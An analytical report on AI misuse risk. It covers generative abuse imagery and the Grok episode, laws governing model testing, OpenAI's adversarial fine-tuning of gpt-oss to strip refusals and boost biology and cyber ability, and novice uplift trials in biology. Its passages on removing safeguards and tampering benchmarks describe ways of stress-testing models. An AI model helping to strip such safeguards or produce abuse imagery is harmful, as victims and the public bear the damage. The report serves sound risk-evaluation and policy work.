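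Technology companies in the United States report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The center received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse imagery while checking data for training its AI models. These reports reveal a serious problem with training data, but they are not evidence that anyone used AI to make the images. The roughly fifteenfold increase in reports was mostly due to Amazon's screening, so it is not a reliable measure of growth in misuse.

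### Modified open models and the Grok episode

Offenders modify ordinary image models to produce abuse imagery more readily, sometimes of a particular child, and sell the modified versions to one another. A UK government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes this trade and mentions a web page where the IWF found links to models depicting 128 named victims. Adults are targets too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), an audit of public model-sharing sites, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. The audit measured supply, and download counts are a poor measure of harm because a person who downloads a model may make thousands of images with it or none.

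xAI's chatbot Grok caused a related harm, although its users had no access to its weights. In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in revealing clothing. Grok's account posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that showed children.

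The estimate for children implies roughly 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone is about 20% in either direction. The definition matters more, because the group counted people in underwear and swimwear, and many such pictures would fall outside the legal definition the IWF applies. The group also did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Comparing the 23,000 with the IWF's 6,310 therefore cannot show which route does more harm. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of an exchange in Parliament, a UK minister confirms that a number of the Grok cases were illegal but gives no figure.

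On 9 January xAI restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, and the following week it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok on photographs of themselves and of colleagues who had agreed to take part. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests, and to 29 of 43 later in the month. A developer's control over a closed model prevents much less misuse when its safeguards fail this often.

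Free tools for making such pictures had existed for years before the episode, but Grok seems to have drawn in a great many people who had never sought them out, because it was already inside an app they used and it published the pictures where people who knew the victim could see them. The number of attempts can rise sharply when a familiar capability becomes more convenient. An assessor who compared only capabilities might well have missed this and concluded that Grok added no marginal risk.

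This harm therefore does not depend on open models, and a rule that covered only open-weight models would have missed Grok. Openness still makes a difference, because xAI could reduce the abuse by changing one service, whereas no developer can withdraw a modified model from people's computers. The IWF's analysts also saw offenders start using the open video models of 2025 as soon as they appeared. The published counts do not divide images by the model that made them, so it is unknown how much open models and hosted services each contribute to the total.

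Many cases don't fit neatly into either category. The IWF has found subscription sites that generate abuse imagery for their customers, and apps that "nudify" ordinary photographs. The operator of such a site can run a downloaded model on its own servers, so customers never handle the weights. The model's original developer has no control over the site, but the police can pursue its operator.

### The legal obstacle to testing

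Harm can be counted only after people have suffered it, so a developer would ideally test a model before releasing it. But the output a tester is looking for is illegal, so someone who asks a model for an abuse image to check that it refuses may commit a crime if the model produces one. Reuters could test Grok with photographs of consenting adults, but children cannot give such consent.

In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) acknowledged on behalf of the UK Home Office that the law either blocked companies from testing for such material or made testing a significant legal risk. Companies therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The government's bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse imagery. Hanson's amendments of November 2025 widened this power to cover extreme pornography,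 intimate images made without consent, and other help with child abuse, such as advice on grooming.

The power became law in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a company that began testing relying on the Act alone could still be prosecuted. For a tester to be protected, ministers must write regulations that create the defence, both Houses of Parliament must approve them, and the Secretary of State must authorise that particular tester, possibly with conditions. The Act sets no deadline for these steps.

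This kind of authorisation is a form of managed access in which the government vets the testers. Outside researchers without it could not lawfully repeat a developer's test, so only a small group could check a claim that a model is safe. The power also permits testing without requiring it, and the IWF objects that no UK law obliges companies to test their models before release or to share the results.

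Testing only the original version of an open-weight model is not enough, because offenders will modify it. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* envisages that authorised organisations could possess offenders' modified models to study them. For everyone else, the Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised to make child abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. Publishing the original model remains lawful even if others later misuse it, because the offence is not aimed at developers of ordinary models.

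The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful internet content, to AI services that generate illegal material. This power would apply more directly to services like Grok. The government must report on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it has put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

### Controls on distribution

The US Congress concentrated on the publication and removal of images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request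 and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

The Act applies whichever model made the image, and enforcing it does not require testing any model. But victims have to discover the image and ask for its removal, and by then many people may have seen it. The Act does not address images that their maker keeps private. During the Grok episode, the removal duty had not yet taken effect, and it was unclear how the criminal offence would apply when a chatbot's account, not the user's, posted the image. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would remove lawful material without checking requests properly.

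Generated images also weaken the older method of detecting known abuse images, in which platforms match uploads against a list of digital fingerprints. This matching cannot detect a picture that no analyst has seen. Rules that the UK regulator Ofcom finalised in November 2026 would also require large platforms to look for previously unseen material. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the requirement covers only content that users share publicly and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. Ofcom has no power to make companies scan people's devices. The new detection tools and the hotlines' counts will miss most images that offenders make at home with a downloaded model and exchange in encrypted chats.

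## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before an irreversible release

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that the models needed further safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

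Earlier developers of open models, including Google and Meta, mostly estimated potential harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. These refusal rates describe the model as released, before anyone has switched off its filters or trained away its refusals. Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so protective measures can at best make that training tedious. People have already modified thousands of open text models in this way.

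A developer cannot take back an open release, so it has to estimate beforehand what a skilled adversary could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made this estimate for gpt-oss-120b by taking the adversary's role. All five authors worked at OpenAI.

### The "High" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities the company tests for and what it does if it finds them. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, "High" and "Critical".

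In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give meaningful help to novices who want to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures the help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline from before modern chatbots. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

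OpenAI can deploy a model rated High only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The safeguards it lists against malicious users are refusals that withstand attempts to bypass them, monitoring of use, and limiting access to trusted people. An adversary with the weights can remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring and access limits. A High rating would therefore probably have ruled out publishing gpt-oss.

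A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises the cybersecurity threshold as vague. Its author worries that models could help human hackers enormously before they automate anything, but is less concerned about misuse of hosted models, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer can then withdraw the model. This reassurance doesn't apply to open-weight models, which the developer can't withdraw after release.

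### Playing the adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this adversary could substantially modify gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch.

The second assumption depends more on skill than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At the $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy paid for nanochat, this comes to about $6.3 million. An adversary at the upper end of the assumed budget could therefore afford the computing for one successful run, but would still need the data and expertise.

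The testers fine-tuned gpt-oss, which means they trained the finished model further. They first made a version that almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. They then made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity, and gave both tools such as a web browser. They left out the third field because they thought gpt-oss was far from High there and that a little more training would not change this. OpenAI described the procedure only in outline and did not publish the modified weights.

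OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. o3, which the company had judged to be below High, was the reference point for absolute danger. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The open-weight models represented what an adversary could already download.

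In the biology tests, the model wrote answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, answered questions that required knowledge usually gained only from experience, and identified errors in laboratory protocols. For one new test, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text, and five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps.

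### What the tests found

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | 20% | above | below | about level with all three |
| Knowledge from experience | 80% | below | one point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
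| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above all three |
| Professional capture-the-flag | not measured | not measured | 3 points below | not compared |
| Cyber ranges, without hints | not measured | not measured | both 0% | not compared |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% is the score for the experts' most common answers taken together, and most individual experts did worse. The 36.4% is the score that a fifth of the experts exceeded. On the test of knowledge from experience, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 in the study, but o3 scored higher in the model card, which tested the final release version. A one-point gap means little in either direction, since some confidence intervals are several points wide.

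SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run four further tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Training made much less difference in cybersecurity than in biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve its performance, but none added more than four percentage points.

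An attacker can also simply let a model try again. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts:

**share solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))**

Here p is the chance of success per attempt, and α is 1 if attempts are independent and lower if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If p is 10%, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is about 72% when α is 1, but only 31% when α is 0.5. Based on the fitted curve, solving 75% of the challenges would take 367 attempts.

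Wallace and colleagues thought someone searching publicly available code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The first case is more worrying for an open-weight model, because the price of running models keeps falling and nobody can revoke the user's access.

### An absolute test and a relative one

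OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that makes recommendations under the framework, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after the modifications. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It published the weights on 5 August 2025.

The first conclusion comes from an absolute test of whether the model is too dangerous to release, regardless of what else is available. The second comes from a relative test of its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider both, because a series of small advances could otherwise take open models past the High threshold unnoticed.

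How gpt-oss compared with other models depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. While the tests were under way, other companies published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Because the baseline had moved, the release looked less significant within weeks, although gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous.

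Even with the new models included, gpt-oss was clearly ahead on the unpublished protocols, arguably the most informative biology test because no model could have seen the answers in training. But the comparison favored gpt-oss, because the testers had not fine-tuned the three Chinese models or given them the same tools. It therefore understated what an adversary could already get from those models. When the testers compared the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, another open model came close to it or beat it on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk small but cautioned that the results were noisy.

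The absolute result depends on the comparison with o3. The modified gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3, and o3 was below High, so gpt-oss was too. But o3 was not far below High, having beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and it did the same with GPT-5 in August, although it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This precaution is relatively easy to take with a closed model, because the company can add safeguards and still sell access, but with gpt-oss it could have meant abandoning the release.

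None of the tests involved novices, although the definition of High refers to them. Questions about protocols test part of what a novice would need to know, but not whether someone with little experience could carry out the work.

### Did the testers try hard enough?

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. If their effort falls short of an adversary's, they will underestimate the danger. OpenAI was well placed to do this because it knew the model well and used training methods that few others could match. It also collected data that a novice would probably have struggled to assemble, which supports its argument that the result was an upper estimate for novices working alone.

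But a novice could use a model that someone more skilled has modified. Offenders who make abuse imagery already trade image models modified by other people, and a modified gpt-oss could be shared in the same way. A skilled team would need to succeed only once for everyone who downloads its version to benefit. The realistic comparison is therefore with the most capable group willing to publish its work, and that group might not intend any harm.

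METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods, but OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. Their tools were basic, whereas other researchers had improved performance by dividing work between several copies of a model. They also did not try large-scale further training on biology texts, including those OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

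Wallace and colleagues suggest that an adversary might not quickly gain much by adding those texts back. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology material in several of the datasets it used for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This result also suggests that filtering may be a weak safeguard. But Casper and colleagues report that other groups have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering, and conclude that success may depend on how developers do it.

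### Better tools after release

Wallace and colleagues tried to find the "ceiling" for misuse, but OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. OpenAI kept this position in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

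Suppose the testers measure a capability c, the threshold is T, and later tools and techniques add a gain g. The model stays below the threshold only while

**c + g < T.**

The developer of a closed model can repeat the test as g grows and add safeguards before the sum reaches T. If the model is open, the developer has to leave enough room below T at release for every gain that anyone will make while people still use it. OpenAI published estimates of c for gpt-oss, but no T for biology and no forecast of g. Better software around the model might also reduce the general failings that held it back in cybersecurity, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

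Later closed models give an idea of the pace of progress, but they don't measure g. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Because these are different models, the increase doesn't show that gpt-oss would have improved nearly as much with better tools.

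OpenAI's o3 quickly stopped being a demanding standard for comparison. OpenAI later rated several closed models High in cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026 it rated Astra Critical, meaning that with suitable tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

An adversary in late 2026 has little reason to choose gpt-oss when stronger open models are available. This progress matters more for future releases. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and a developer that follows OpenAI's rules could not then use low test scores to justify publishing the weights. The researchers thought safe releases would need new approaches, such as training that stops users from adapting a model to certain tasks and more investment in society's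 defences.

### Who checked the work

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method while OpenAI could still change it. They saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial of the procedure on o4-mini. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. OpenAI added the test with unpublished protocols, trained the model more on finding errors in protocols, and separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability.

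OpenAI rejected the other three urgent recommendations and explained why. It decided against using a more elaborate way to choose among the model's attempts on every test, because partial trials suggested the gains would be small. A reviewer considered the test on published protocols an imperfect measure of real laboratory work, but OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a major gap. OpenAI also declined to calculate how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give, because closed models rarely refused most of the questions.

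METR made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out eight and partly addressed one. In the partly addressed one, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. So although outsiders can see how gpt-oss compared with o3, they can't check how close either model came to High.

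The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. SecureBio's part was more independent in one respect, because its staff tested a modified model themselves.

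### Tests by other developers

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published the results of adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. Other developers may have run such tests privately, but users and regulators cannot take unpublished results into account.

Outside researchers can fill part of the gap, because they can download the weights too. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes and compared the models' dangerous capabilities with and without them. The difference grew with model size, so a low score for a large model with its safeguards in place is especially poor evidence of safety.

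*TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. It also cites a finding that the best such defences have lasted only several hundred steps of hostile training in independent tests, although inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands.

These projects mostly measure how well a model's safeguards survive and what the model can do without them. OpenAI also tried to add ability in each field, which takes more money and specialised data. Outsiders usually get the weights only when the public does, so their results come too late to affect the release they examine.

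Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, wrote in November 2026 that developers should not release a model openly without first testing its worst case under adversarial fine-tuning. They also want auditors to have full access to the model's weights and internal workings. The tests they propose would cover many more kinds of modification than OpenAI's did, including merging a model with others and training a new model on its output.

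## Biology trials with novices: does an available model help?

The tests of gpt-oss measured what the model knew, but not whether novices could extract and use that knowledge. Companies and research groups have studied this in controlled uplift trials since 2023. Participants wrote plans in the early trials and were working in a laboratory by 2025.

### How a controlled trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers in their threat model, usually with some education and little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assign each person to work with or without the AI model. If participants chose for themselves, the more confident and technically minded might prefer the model, and their success would be mistaken for an effect of the model. With random assignment, any initial differences between the groups are due to chance, which the analysis can account for.

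The control group usually has the internet but no AI, because a real attacker could search the web anyway. This baseline is harder to maintain now that search engines show AI-generated answers, so researchers have to block those as well as chatbots.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so participants do a proxy task. In a planning trial, they write a plan and experts grade it. In a laboratory trial, they do harmless work that requires similar skills. Graders can approve a plan that would fail in the laboratory. Laboratory trials avoid that problem, but they usually start in a fully equipped room, so they don't test whether participants could obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention.

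The graders should not know which group produced the work, and the researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any results. If a trial has five outcomes, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers who chose the main outcome afterwards could therefore find uplift fairly often where there was none.

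### Planning trials and Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

In January 2024 the US research organisation RAND published a study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64), according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. But with 15 teams, RAND was likely to detect only a very large effect.

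OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study did not establish that GPT-4 helped either group, or that it helped experts more.

In trials, Anthropic asked novices to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to figures that Gupta and colleagues cite, novices with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only internet access, and novices with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

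In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) of its safety policy, the first time it had applied that level's safeguards. These combine stronger protection against theft of the model's weights with measures, such as automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges, to stop people using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not concluded that the model was. It released Sonnet 4 under the less demanding ASL-2.

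*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the novice trials as one factor in the decision and notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. A trial that small is weak evidence for any particular amount of uplift. But Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, and a small trial that pointed to a sizeable benefit was enough to cast doubt on that.

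### The Active Site laboratory trial

None of these trials showed whether people with better plans do better work in a laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this with 153 novices between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial was then the largest public one of its kind, as earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer.

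Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

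The five tasks were a preparatory skill, three core tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus, and a measurement task. Active Site chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out the whole process. Two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together before staff assessed them. The preregistered main outcome was success in all three core tasks. In the main analysis, the team counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished.

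| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory skill | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| First core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Second core task | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Third core task | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measurement task | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
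| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Every confidence interval includes zero, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of uplift was in the first core task, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly all sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. That difference is significant on its own, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several outcomes.

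The team also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because someone who never starts a task also misses all of its later steps. Still, it fits the rest of the data and suggests that the models helped people get started and make progress, even though few finished.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, and have published their analysis code. But outsiders would need the companies' cooperation to repeat the trial with unfiltered closed models.

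### What the trial could have missed

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, a small amount of chance variation could have reversed the difference. A confidence interval shows how much chance could plausibly have affected the result.

Hong and colleagues used a method that first finds a range for each group's underlying completion rate. If x people out of n succeed, p is x/n and z is 1.96 for a 95% range, then the two ends of the range are

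**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

This gives 2.0% to 12.6% for the group with models and 2.8% to 14.5% for the control group. The top of the interval for the difference combines the distance from the first group's result up to its upper limit with the distance from the control group's result down to its lower limit:

**−1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = 6.9**

The same calculation for the bottom of the interval gives −9.9, so the models might have lowered the completion rate by as much as 10 points or raised it by as much as 7. A rise of 6.9 points would more than double the control group's 6.6%, so "no significant difference" is compatible with a considerable effect.

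The team expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and the control group's completion rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which would have raised the completion rate to about 12.3%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17.4%.

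Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that models make success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The importance of an effect of that size depends on how laboratory uplift translates into attacks, and there are only forecasts of that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the study with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The mid-2025 models almost certainly provided less than a fivefold uplift. Before seeing the results, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) and subject experts had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, overestimating both the novices' ability and the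 models' help. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's predictions.

### Larger effects at the computer

Models made a much bigger difference in a trial with computer-based biology problems. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People using models did better on seven of the eight sets, and overall accuracy was about 17% with models, compared with about 5% without.

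Novices were about 3.4 times as accurate with models as without them. The published headline says 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the 4.16 figure and infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The direction of that comparison is probably right, but the two trials differed in more than the kind of work. Only the 47 participants with a science or engineering background were randomly assigned. The other ten alternated between working with and without models.

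The one exception among the eight sets was a long design problem for which everyone received the research paper documenting the method they needed. The control group scored 58% and the group with models 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have helped mainly by finding the right source, which was unnecessary once everyone had the paper.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so this comparison probably exaggerates what the novices achieved. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so many participants either failed to get the best available answer or rejected it.

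Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, studied written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group planned with a model from the start. The others planned with a search engine, and some of them revised their plans with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had written each one.

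The model's instructions were sometimes rated as equivalent to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift (a statistically significant benefit of meaningful size) only for radiological weapons. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so their estimate of its help with revision may include improvement that came from having a second day to work.

Developers of open-weight models have begun to run trials too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither Beam, the company's first open-weight model, nor Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave novices material uplift on a planning task. Comparing a new model with an existing one comes closer to measuring marginal risk than comparing it with internet access alone. But the sample was small, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

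Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. They are far fewer than novices, but each starts with a much higher chance of success, so even a modest improvement for them could add more to expected harm. The larger laboratory trials have not tested this.

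### Why benchmarks and laboratory results disagree

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But novices with access to o3 and similar models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without access.

Part of the explanation may be that experts write benchmark questions, so the questions contain the relevant details in the right terms. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention or be able to recognise a wrong answer. Benchmark material is also tidier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 benchmark tasks based on raw experimental data, because older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

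Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, though pictures might have improved the advice. However, heavier users of the models did no better in the first core task, so more use might not have been enough.

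People who see hands-on skill as the main barrier to biological weapons took the trial as evidence that benchmarks overstate the danger. Others replied that mid-2025 models were not good enough, in which case the next few releases could remove the barrier.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) present evidence for the second view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that also helped test gpt-oss, reviewed participants' chats and notebooks for the second core task. Participants began that task by choosing components and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right components. Only 12 completed the task, so most appeared to have failed at the manual work.

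But many of the 56 had requested wrong components along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 and 21% of the 56. The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

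The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, because people who made the right choice at the computer may also have been better in the laboratory. More than half of the 29 still failed, so hands-on skill clearly mattered. These counts cover only people with models, so they can't show how much uplift better advice would have produced. But wrong advice was a large enough problem that the trial is poor evidence about models that give better advice.

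### Results that describe superseded models

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models launched during the trial, according to an account by one of the people who ran it (METR, 2026). Participants received some of these as they appeared, but GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. The results came out in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. By the time SecureBio and RAND published their reanalysis in November, most of the models in the trial were well over a year old.

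A shortage of people who can run a large trial well limits the number of trials more than money does, according to METR, which estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Adding another model to an existing trial is fairly easy, since most of the cost is in recruiting participants and setting up the work.

The account proposes running a trial about every six months and benchmarking each new model in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. Until a trial finished, society would have to tolerate some risk from models already in use, so the account limits the plan to releases that developers can reverse.

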